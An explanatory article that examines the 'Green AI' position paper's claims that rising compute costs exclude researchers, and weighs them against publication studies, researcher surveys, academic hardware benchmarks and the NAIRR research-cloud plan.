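# Roy Schwartz's "Green AI" argument on computing costs and access to AI research

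## What "Green AI" argued about who can do AI research

In the position paper *Green AI* (2019), Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah A. Smith and Oren Etzioni argued that AI research had become too damaging to the environment and too expensive for many of the people who would like to take part in it. They did the work at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and posted the paper online that July. A revised version (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the December issue of *Communications of the ACM*.

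"Green AI" is about deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. These networks contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means running examples through it and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. The processing power this takes is called compute, and most of it comes from GPUs, chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Google's TPUs do the same job. A GPU-day is one GPU working for one day, so 4 GPUs working for 18 days make 72 GPU-days.

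Researchers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, the stage that takes the most computation, and then adapt it to a particular task with far less data. They also have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment during training. Researchers can rarely work out the best values from theory, so they train the model many times with different settings and keep the best result.

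### From rising costs to exclusion

"Green AI" starts from a 2018 estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the compute used to train leading models rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every few months. Schwartz and his colleagues blamed the field's incentives. Papers win attention with "state-of-the-art" results, meaning higher accuracy on a shared test than any earlier system had reported, and the leaderboards that rank systems typically leave out how much computation that accuracy required. They called research that gains accuracy through massive computation "Red AI."

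To show how strong the incentive was, "Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and recorded the main contribution each one claimed. Of the sampled papers, 90% at ACL 2018 (language processing), 80% at NeurIPS 2018 (machine learning in general) and 75% at CVPR 2019 (computer vision) targeted accuracy. Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR argued for a new efficiency result. NeurIPS fits this pattern less well, since 55% of its papers dealt with efficiency in some form, often through theorems about how quickly an algorithm learns.

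This is a small sample. If it held 20 papers per conference, as the round percentages suggest, the CVPR figure is compatible with a true share from about 53% to 89%. The sample also records only what the papers were about, not who wrote them or who wanted to write one but could not.

The next step concerns price. The two versions give these figures for three language models of 2018 and 2019:

| Model | Chips and time | Chip-days | Cost given in 2019 | Cost given in 2020 |
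|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (Google) | 64 TPUs, 4 days | 256 | none | $7,000 |
| Grover (Allen Institute) | 256 TPUs, 2 weeks | 3,584 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| XLNet | 512 TPUs, 2.5 days | 1,280 | up to $250,000, in a footnote | over $60,000 |

The dollar figures are rough. Dividing the 2020 costs by the chip-days gives about $27 per chip-day for BERT-large, $7 for Grover and $47 for XLNet, so the estimates probably rest on different assumptions about chips and rental prices. Each estimate also covers only one training run, and twenty runs of BERT-large to try out settings would cost $140,000.

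Researchers need enough hardware as well as money. Training RoBERTa, another model of the period, took about 25,000 GPU-hours, or nearly three years on one GPU. According to Schwartz and colleagues, nobody could reproduce the best BERT-large or XLNet results on a single GPU.

From this they concluded that many researchers, especially in academia, "lack the resources to work in many high-profile areas". They offer little support for this last step. They cite a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum that estimated the carbon footprint of several language models and, according to *Green AI*, warned that expense was raising barriers to participation in the field. Neither version of *Green AI* contains a survey of researchers, a count of papers by institution or a figure for the hardware that a typical university group owns. The prices make the conclusion plausible, but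 they alone don't show how many people were shut out, or from which kinds of work.

### The remedies

Schwartz and colleagues proposed Green AI as the alternative, meaning research that takes computational cost into account and tries to reduce it. Their test was whether "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a paper good enough for a premier conference.

"Green AI" centrally proposed that researchers report the number of floating-point operations, or FPO, behind each result. FPO counts basic additions and multiplications, including those used in hyperparameter trials. Other measures are hard to compare between laboratories because carbon emissions depend on the local power supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters can also mislead. The image-recognition model AlexNet has more parameters than its successor ResNet but does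 far less arithmetic.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that FPO does not account for memory, which matters a good deal for access. A model that does not fit into the memory of one GPU is hard to use for someone who owns one GPU, however few operations it needs. They also slightly weakened their claim about the measure, describing FPO as "strongly" correlated with running time in 2019 and "often" correlated with it in 2020.

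Alongside FPO, Schwartz and colleagues asked for a price tag, which would report what it cost to develop, train and run a model, and for curves that plot performance against budget. The curves are perhaps the most useful of these proposals for a poorly equipped group. Which of two models performs better can depend on how much compute went into tuning them, so a single score may be of little use to someone with a tenth of the budget. A curve, or results for training on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, lets that person compare the models at a size they can afford. Schwartz and colleagues also wanted conferences to advise reviewers to value efficiency even where accuracy does not improve, and they encouraged organisations to keep releasing pretrained models, which spares others the cost of retraining.

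*Green AI* tries to lower the amount of computing that good research requires, and leaves the distribution of hardware as it is. Neither version of the paper calls on governments or companies to supply universities with computing. That is the approach behind national research clouds, which are publicly organised facilities that researchers at many institutions can apply to use.

### Does efficiency bring inclusion?

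Schwartz and colleagues summarised the cost of a result in one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

"Green AI" presents a formula in which the cost of a result (R) grows in proportion to the cost of processing a single example (E), the size of the training dataset (D) and the number of hyperparameter trials (H), so halving any one of these three halves the total. The paper describes the formula as a simplification; among other things, it leaves out how many times the training passes over the data.

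An invented example shows what the formula implies for access. Suppose a study needs 20 trials of 4 GPU-days each, or 80 GPU-days in total. If doubling the number of GPUs always halves the time, a university group with 4 GPUs finishes in 20 days, and a company with 1,024 GPUs finishes in under two hours. If a new method then halves E, the group needs 10 days and the company just under an hour. Both finish sooner, but the company is still 256 times as fast.

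Whether the group is now "included" depends on its goal. If it had a deadline in two weeks, it can now do a study that it couldn't do before. If it was competing with the company for the best result, little has changed, because the company can use its savings to run twice as many trials or use twice as much data.

A general model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, has the same two sides. They treat performance p as a function of the money i invested in training compute:

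p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Improvement in either has what they call an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. They report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Improvement also has a performance effect, in which any given budget, including a large one, buys more performance. In their model, the biggest spenders reach each new capability first, moderately funded developers follow, and individuals and academics arrive last, by which time the leaders have moved on.

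The model is conceptual, and its curves are not estimated from data. Pilz and colleagues start with simplifying assumptions and then drop them. One is that everyone's spending stays constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. Another is that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, but OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Both corrections widen the gap. A third narrows it, because people can use models that they could never have trained, as when Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023. Such open-weight models continue the practice that *Green AI* had praised.

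Some efficient methods may also inherently favour large laboratories. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithmic improvements that help little or not at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. He uses made-up numbers to illustrate this with a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at small scale and 4 at large scale. In the example above, those factors would turn an advantage of 256 to 1 into about 930 to 1.

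The arithmetic above applies only to cheaper methods. The case for inclusion seems stronger for the request that reviewers give credit for efficiency. Under that rule, a student who matches an existing result at a tenth of the cost has a publishable paper, whatever a company does with its 1,024 GPUs. Large laboratories can write efficiency papers too, and testing a cheaper way to pretrain a model may itself take many pretraining runs. Still, changing what counts as a contribution could help people whose hardware stays the same.

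### Diminishing returns

*Green AI* also rests on the premise that Red AI yields diminishing returns. Schwartz and colleagues described the relationship between performance and model size as "at best logarithmic", meaning that each equal gain in performance requires the model to grow by the same factor. For example, the image-recognition model ResNeXt needed almost 35% more operations than ResNet for a 0.5% gain in accuracy.

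Diminishing returns alone do not let a smaller laboratory catch up with a larger one. On an exactly logarithmic curve, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of performance, and a laboratory with 256 times as much compute is eight doublings ahead. A method that halves the compute everyone needs moves both laboratories up by one doubling, so the gap stays the same. The smaller laboratory can catch up only if the curve flattens more than a logarithmic one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and the leader had little left to gain.

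In 2019 and 2020 it was an open question whether deep learning in general would reach such a point. New evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the independent AI evaluator METR, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve that Kaplan (2026) released on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing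 the frontier*.

This is strong evidence against a plateau but much weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because METR's graph shows loss by release date, while the premise concerns performance per unit of compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis, which is what the question requires. Without it, a steep fall could mean that each operation now lowers loss more, or that OpenAI used far more operations. LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours a mixed explanation in which two years of delayed research and several postponed increases in compute arrived together. This would also fit the long flat stretch before the drop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little the measure changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also relays the philosopher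 Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

Researchers without large budgets are further behind whether more spending or unpublished methods produced the fall in loss. If unpublished methods did, cheaper hardware would not solve the problem.

### What became of the claim about inclusion

Schwartz and colleagues softened their definitions between the 2019 and 2020 versions of *Green AI*. In 2019 they defined Green AI as research that yields new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". In 2020 they changed this to "while taking into account the computational cost", and added "while disregarding the cost" to the definition of Red AI. A very large training run could hardly be green under the 2019 wording, but under the 2020 wording a laboratory that spends heavily while measuring its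 costs and trying to economise has a fair case for not being red.

The claim about poorer countries changed more. The 2019 abstract includes researchers "from emerging economies" among those whom costs keep out of deep learning. The phrase appears nowhere else in that version, which has no data by country. The 2020 article omits it, and the corresponding passage refers only to "academics, students, and researchers". In the conclusion, the "inclusiveness challenges" of Red AI likewise became just its "challenges". The 2020 article dropped the international part of the claim but still addressed access to research. Its introductory blurb promises greater inclusivity and says that deep learning "should not require the deepest pockets".

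Both versions of "Green AI" grant that Red AI contributes valuable science, and both offer Green AI as "a valuable option" rather than a requirement. The 2020 version adds an explicit concession that many projects can share the cost of an expensive model, because one team trains it and others reuse it as a component without retraining. This is a substantial concession because it means that the price of training a model from scratch overstates the price of doing research with it, and that the barrier is highest for people who want to study pretraining itself.

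Schwartz has continued to raise inclusion since then. According to the summary of the Practical AI podcast episode *Green AI*, which featured him and Dodge as guests, the focus on accuracy "increases research inequality". In the abstract of his conference talk *Green AI*, Schwartz (2023) listed a lack of inclusiveness within the research community among the "troubling side-effects" of growing computation, ahead of the environmental footprint. He again proposed reporting computational budgets and judging research partly by efficiency. The paper's page on the Schwartz Lab website, *Green AI*, still carries the 2019 abstract, including its reference to emerging economies.

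Other researchers have used the term mainly in its environmental sense. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in *Green AI*, reviewed 103 studies and based their definition on energy, carbon, water and the materials in hardware. In their survey of earlier research, they spend one sentence on the idea that lower requirements could open the field to under-resourced institutions.

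## What publication records show about industry dominance

"Green AI" listed the prices of training runs but did not count the researchers who had dropped out. A year later, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) attempted such a count in *The De-democratization of AI*. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019 and used author affiliations to examine whether deep learning had changed who published. The data are old, but they cover the years when the gap in access opened.

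### Who gained after 2012

AI conferences were growing anyway, so comparing author lists before and after deep learning would show little about its effect. Ahmed and Wahed instead estimated what would have happened without it, treating the 2012 ImageNet contest as a sudden shock. AlexNet, trained on GPUs, won that year and surprised most of the field, so firms and universities had little chance to adjust their research in advance. Ahmed and Wahed compared ten AI conferences with 47 others, in areas such as software engineering and mobile computing, that they assumed deep learning had barely affected.

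Their technique, the generalized synthetic control method, rests on this model:

Y_it = δ_it·θ_it + β·x_it + λ_i·f_t + α_i + η_t + ε_it

Y_it is the number of papers that a group, such as large technology firms, had at conference i in year t, and x_it is the total number of papers there. α_i captures lasting differences between conferences, and η_t captures whatever affected all of them in a given year. Some hidden trends (f_t) affect conferences unequally, and λ_i measures how strongly they affect conference i. δ_it equals 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onward and 0 otherwise, so θ_it is the effect of the shock. The last term is noise.

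The method estimates the hidden trends from the non-AI conferences. It then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to measure how closely that conference followed the trends, and predicts its count for every later year as if the shock had never happened. The effect is the actual count minus the prediction, averaged over conferences and years. If the method predicts 60 papers from a group and 100 appear, the effect is +40.

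The table shows the number of papers per AI conference per year. The firms are 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500, and the university ranks come from the QS World University Rankings.

| Group | Full credit to every group on a paper | Credit divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not distinguishable from zero) | −6.1 |
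| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not distinguishable from zero) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The losses mean that universities published fewer papers than predicted, given the size of the conference. A university ranked 250th may have published more AI papers than before and still have fallen short of the prediction.

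The two large gains also overlap, because the first column counts a paper by Google and Stanford once for each group. Joint papers between the technology firms and top-50 universities rose by about 21 per conference, nearly half of the firms' total gain. The firms' joint papers with universities ranked 301–500 rose by only 4. Dividing the credit removes the double counting and roughly halves the gains, but also extends the losses to universities ranked 51–200.

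The loss for universities ranked 201–300 stayed at 14 or 15 papers when Ahmed and Wahed used the 2011 QS ranking or the US News ranking instead. The loss for those ranked 301–500 was no longer distinguishable from zero under US News. Ahmed and Wahed also ran the analysis on software engineering conferences and with a fictitious shock in 2009, and found no effect in either test. The published results of both tests concern technology firms, so they support the finding about universities only indirectly.

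Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States had little presence at the AI conferences before deep learning, and its rise made no measurable difference to that. Only 24 of the 55 on the list had published at any of the conferences in twenty years. The barriers that kept the others out probably existed before GPUs became important.

### Compute, talent and data

To connect the gap to compute, Ahmed and Wahed analysed abstracts from AAAI, a general AI conference, for 2012 to 2018. They scored terms by TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's frequency in an abstract by the logarithm of its rarity across all abstracts, so common words count for little. Large firms scored higher than universities on deep learning terms such as "convolutional neural network". Firms and top-50 universities scored higher on GPUs than universities ranked 301–500. The lower-ranked universities scored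 higher on older methods such as support vector machines and on computational cost. A shortage of compute would produce this pattern, but the abstracts don't show why groups chose their methods.

A second test used OpenAI's estimates of the compute used to train each year's best-known models. After 2012, a one-standard-deviation rise in compute was associated with 29 more papers per conference from firms, 4 more from top-50 universities, and fewer from universities ranked below 100. But because the compute figure for each year is the same for every institution, anything else that rose over the same period, such as pay for AI researchers, could produce much the same pattern.

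Talent and data may therefore also explain the gap, which Ahmed and Wahed attribute to compute only "in part". Researchers had written down little of what made deep learning work, so expertise spread mostly through people, and large firms were hiring those people. Ahmed and Wahed cite one count in which firms recruited 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The same firms owned large private datasets. The 2012 result made chips, experts and data more valuable at the same time, so comparing the years before and after it cannot separate their effects.

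The success of the top-50 universities is also hard to explain by compute alone. Ahmed and Wahed describe these universities as having less compute than firms, yet the universities gained almost as many papers. Skilled staff and corporate partners probably account for a good part of that gain.

### Who makes the leading models

Industry's lead is much larger in building models than in publishing papers. Ahmed and Wahed returned to the subject with Neil Thompson in a 2023 article in *Science*, which Eastwood summarised in *Study* for MIT's business school. They found that industry models had on average 29 times as many parameters, a rough stand-in for compute, as academic ones. Companies made 96% of the largest models and, alone or with universities, held the lead on benchmarks 91% of the time. The article also strengthens the case for talent as a cause, since about 70% of AI PhDs were taking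 jobs in industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) used estimates of training compute to select, from 650 notable models, those in the top quarter for their period. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while teams from industry alone made 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry alone made 16 and academia alone made one.

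Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. The fall was 2.76% for language modelling. This links the shift to compute more closely than a trend over time does, because the academic share fell furthest in the subfields where compute was most important. It is still a correlation, and firms may have hired most heavily in the same subfields.

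According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Academia produced one, and five came from collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art performance, historical significance and high citation rates. These criteria explain part of industry's dominance, because a method that uses less computing but only matches an existing result is less likely to make the list. Schwartz and his colleagues wanted the field to value such methods more.

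### Who writes the papers

Academics still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry, excluding those with unknown affiliations. The count includes journals and minor venues, so these shares are weak evidence of who produces the most competitive work.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test because it covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as Meta's Llama. If a lack of compute kept academics from publishing, the effect should appear here. The researchers found 5,889 papers about foundation models among the 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. They then added rejected and withdrawn submissions from one of the eight, the International Conference on Learning Representations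 (ICLR), and removed duplicates, which brought the sample to 6,517.

In the larger sample, 4,851 papers had a senior author in academia and 1,425 had one in industry. Because each paper is classified by its senior author's sector, a professor's paper with three Google co-authors counts as academic. Ahmed and Wahed would have credited it to both sectors. The 4,851 papers also came from 611 academic institutions, so academia as a whole could do well even if lower-ranked universities lost ground.

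The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Modest hardware was often enough because most of the research started from a model someone else had trained. Nearly half the papers (48.7%) studied inference, meaning the use of a finished model, and 36.1% studied ways of adapting one. Only 13.3% dealt with pretraining, and those papers reported significantly more GPUs. The most common models were from the open-weight Llama family. This reliance on existing models supports the concession about reused models in the 2020 version of "Green AI".

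Rejected ICLR papers used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones and had smaller teams, but the two distributions were very similar. The sample contains about 630 rejected or withdrawn papers, and only around 17% of all the papers include a GPU count. If that share also holds for rejected papers, the comparison rests on roughly a hundred of them. Hao and colleagues conclude that greater computing power makes publication in top venues more likely, but their data on rejected papers give that claim little support.

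### Citations and GPUs

Papers with company backing attract more citations. Färber (2023) found that papers with at least one author who works for a company receive significantly more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 reached high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company money buys chips, but it also brings well-known collaborators and publicity, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of compute.

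Contrary to the broader trend toward industry dominance, the number of industry papers on Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The six apparently exclude joint work with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven papers on the 2024 list. Companies may also be publishing less of their best research.

For a measure of the hardware itself, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They multiplied the number of GPUs by each chip's theoretical peak speed and took the largest setup that a paper reported:

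Capability = max(number of GPUs × peak speed per GPU)

The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the rated speed of four Nvidia A100 chips. The measure does not account for how long the chips ran, so an afternoon's test and a month of training on the same machines receive the same score.

Capability was far more concentrated than influence. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by capability held 84–90% of all reported capability but only 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of awards. If capability and citations were unrelated, the top fifth would have received about 20% of citations, so its advantage was moderate. After adjusting for topic, venue, year and team size, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic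 from the same year. Adding capability to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation.

The result depends heavily on the measure. On another percentile scale, which compares papers across a broader field, the rise was 1.3 points and could have been zero. In raw citations, tenfold more computing capability went with 61% more citations. A rise from the 50th to the 53rd percentile counts the same as one from the 96th to the 99th, although the second may involve hundreds more citations. Compute seems to matter little to the typical paper's rank and more to how many citations the most successful papers receive.

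These models also include only papers that passed peer review, which may hide part of the advantage. If reviewers favour large experiments, a paper that used one GPU has to be unusually good in other respects to be accepted. Accepted low-compute papers would then be stronger than the rejected ones, and the comparison would understate what hardware contributes.

### How many papers disclose their hardware

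The same data partly show whether papers now carry the price tag that "Green AI" requested. Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers reporting both the type and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Conference rules probably helped, since Hao and colleagues observed higher reporting rates at conferences whose checklists cover computing resources.

Knowing which GPUs a paper used is not enough to work out what its computing cost. Of 240 papers that named their GPUs, Chen and colleagues found only 92 that gave any indication of how much computing the work had consumed. Published GPU counts also tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with survey responses from their first authors, who in 46% of cases reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final version.

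Hao and colleagues' reporting rate of about 17% is almost certainly too low as well. In a check of 312 papers, human readers found GPU counts in 172, while the language model that processed the full sample found them in 116.

### Different outcomes, and what the counts miss

Industry makes nearly all the leading models because training them takes an enormous amount of compute. Academics still write most of the papers, since a group can often get a new, publishable finding from four GPUs and an open-weight model. Citations also depend on topic, timing and reputation, which further weakens their link to hardware. On this evidence, academics have most clearly lost the ability to build the largest models. Lower-ranked universities also lost ground at leading conferences, at least up to 2019, but it is uncertain how much of that was due to compute.

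These records omit projects that nobody attempted. If a doctoral student gives up a pretraining idea for lack of GPUs and writes a paper on prompting instead, the data show a productive researcher with modest computing needs. Identifying such cases would require asking researchers what they gave up. Researchers who query a company's model over the internet may also depend on a great deal of computing without owning or reporting any GPUs.

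Counts that stop in 2025 also predate research by very large teams of AI agents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow break down (Conover, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, 2026). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the computer-checked proof shows they can, under a smooth outside force. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Mathematicians used to need very little compute, but here OpenAI used it to do the research itself, and a publication count would record the result as one paper.

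## What academics have to compute with, and what national research clouds add

Surveys can capture some of the abandoned projects that publication records miss. Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Schwartz and Dodge both worked on the study, which provides some of the evidence that "Green AI" had lacked.

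Of the respondents, 57.4% said that a lack of computing had stopped them from running an important experiment in the previous year. Among the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each and together accounted for about 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey.

The survey gives less support for a simple split between universities and companies. When Lee and colleagues compared job groups in pairs, such as professors and researchers at large companies, they found no statistically significant difference in GPU numbers. This is weak evidence that the groups were equal, because a few people with thousands of GPUs make averages very noisy in a sample this small. Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but also the least trouble running experiments, so their work presumably needed less computing.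 The survey received no responses from Africa.

### Is compute the main shortage?

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that most AI researchers lacked talent and data more than they lacked compute. Its survey of researchers in the United States in mid-2022 received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics.

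Among respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project, and they were similarly worried about future access to compute.

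Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found much more frustration. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, the same as the median in the papers Hao and colleagues examined. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One respondent sometimes waited two to three days for a GPU.

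Much of the disagreement arises because Gelles and colleagues asked people to weigh compute against other needs, while Khandelwal and colleagues asked only about compute. A professor who would spend new money on a programmer may still have too few GPUs. When Gelles and colleagues asked about compute alone, 76% of respondents said that a shortage had made them revise a project at least sometimes in the past two years. The 66% figure sounds worse than it is, because a score of 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to".

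The samples differ too. Khandelwal and colleagues spread their survey by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and people unhappy with their access to GPUs had more reason to respond. Even with a random sample of 50, the 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The Georgetown list has the opposite bias because it drew its academics from authors at 20 leading journals and conferences, so it missed anyone whom costs had already kept from publishing there.

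The surveys were also nearly two years apart. Gelles and colleagues finished theirs a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew far more researchers to large language models. Even then, academics were more likely than industry researchers to say their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The hardest problem is that researchers adapt to the compute they have. One of the Georgetown respondents wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone like this would report modest GPU use, few rejected projects and little concern. In the survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, and that group probably includes both people who had enough and people who had stopped considering ideas that needed more. Concern was highest among the heaviest users, especially academics, which fits this explanation.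 So the Georgetown results are good evidence that most researchers can find worthwhile work on the hardware they have, but much weaker evidence of what they would study with more.

### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what academic hardware can do. Most of their tests used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers had published enough detail for others to repeat the training. Instead of completing each run, they timed a few training steps and extrapolated:

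T = S · (N · t_pass + t_update)

T is the total training time and S is the number of steps, which is 143,000 for Pythia. In each step, the model processes 1,024 pieces of text and then its parameters are updated once. A few GPUs cannot hold that many pieces at once, so they process them in N passes. Each pass takes t_pass, and the update takes t_update. If each of four GPUs can hold 16 pieces, N is 1,024 ÷ (4 × 16), or 16.

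Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter version on 64 GPUs in 3 days (192 GPU-days). To train the same model, four A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, would need 41 days (164 GPU-days) with default settings, or 18 days (72 GPU-days) with the best settings that Khandelwal and colleagues found.

Some of the improvements have no drawback for the user, such as translating the model into code written for the particular GPU. Others save memory but add work. For example, a GPU can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Such methods sometimes speed up training despite the extra work, because the freed memory lets each GPU hold more text and so reduces N.

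Finding the right combination of settings takes some skill. The best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median, so a group that picks its settings arbitrarily may lose more than half its effective computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues published software that searches for good settings automatically. Their result also gives some support to the Georgetown respondents who put talent first, since a good engineer can speed up a group's work as much as doubling its GPUs would.

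The table shows the best times for several sizes of Pythia, along with the time for twenty runs one after another on the A100s.

| Parameters | One run on 4 A100s | Twenty runs on 4 A100s | One run on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 60 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 12 days | 240 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 360 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 3.9 years | 15 days |
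| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 9.3 years | 32 days |

Better settings reduce the computing needed for each example, but the cost equation in "Green AI" also multiplies by the number of trials. A doctoral student could train the 1-billion-parameter model once in under three weeks, but twenty trials would take about a year. The student could run the trials on the 160-million-parameter model instead, but this works only if the findings also hold for larger models. Newer models also use more data. The developers of OLMo-1B, another open model, trained it on ten times as much text as Pythia-1B. Training on that much text would take the student roughly six months instead of 18 days.

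The estimates are somewhat optimistic because they leave out some of the overhead in real runs and assume that nobody else needs the GPUs. Typical respondents to the survey could keep four GPUs for days, and only the better-equipped could keep them for weeks. Only 17% had pretrained even a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues cite other teams that pretrained versions of BERT in a day or less on one to eight GPUs, but those teams changed the model or its training method. Such changes help someone who needs a working model with little compute more than someone who wants to test a claim about an existing model.

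Spending more on hardware mostly makes training faster. A $4,000 machine with two desktop GPUs would train Pythia-1B in 108 days, and a $130,000 machine with four H100s, a newer Nvidia chip, would train it in 8 days. Renting costs more than buying over the long run. Buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 in 2024, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

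### NAIRR's plan and its budget

Researchers whose universities cannot buy such machines may be able to apply to a national research cloud. The largest plan for one in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR. Congress ordered a study in 2020, and a task force of twelve experts from universities, government and private organisations finished it in January 2023. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep them up to date. An operating body would coordinate the system for $55–65 million a year.

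According to slides the National Science Foundation (NSF) prepared in 2024, Congress had not yet appropriated anything for NAIRR. A University of Colorado budget summary lists $30 million for fiscal 2026, far less than the plan's average of $433 million a year. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 for an H100, $30 million would buy about 1,000 chips and leave nothing for servers, electricity or staff. The $30 million and $433 million figures are not fully comparable, because NAIRR also uses supercomputers that federal agencies had already paid for and donations from companies.

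NSF started the NAIRR Pilot in January 2024 by pooling those existing resources. NSF says the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, which includes educators as well as research teams. Demand has exceeded supply to some extent. Slides from the pilot, apparently from spring 2025, show more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, although some of the rest may still have been awaiting a decision.

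The number of projects does not show how much computing each one received. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million hours on H100s, or about 42,000 GPU-days. That would be a large donation to a single research group, but if 800 projects divided it equally, each would get 52 GPU-days, enough to train Pythia-1B once with some time left over. This is only a rough guide to scale, because NAIRR has more than 25 private partners and projects differ greatly in what they need.

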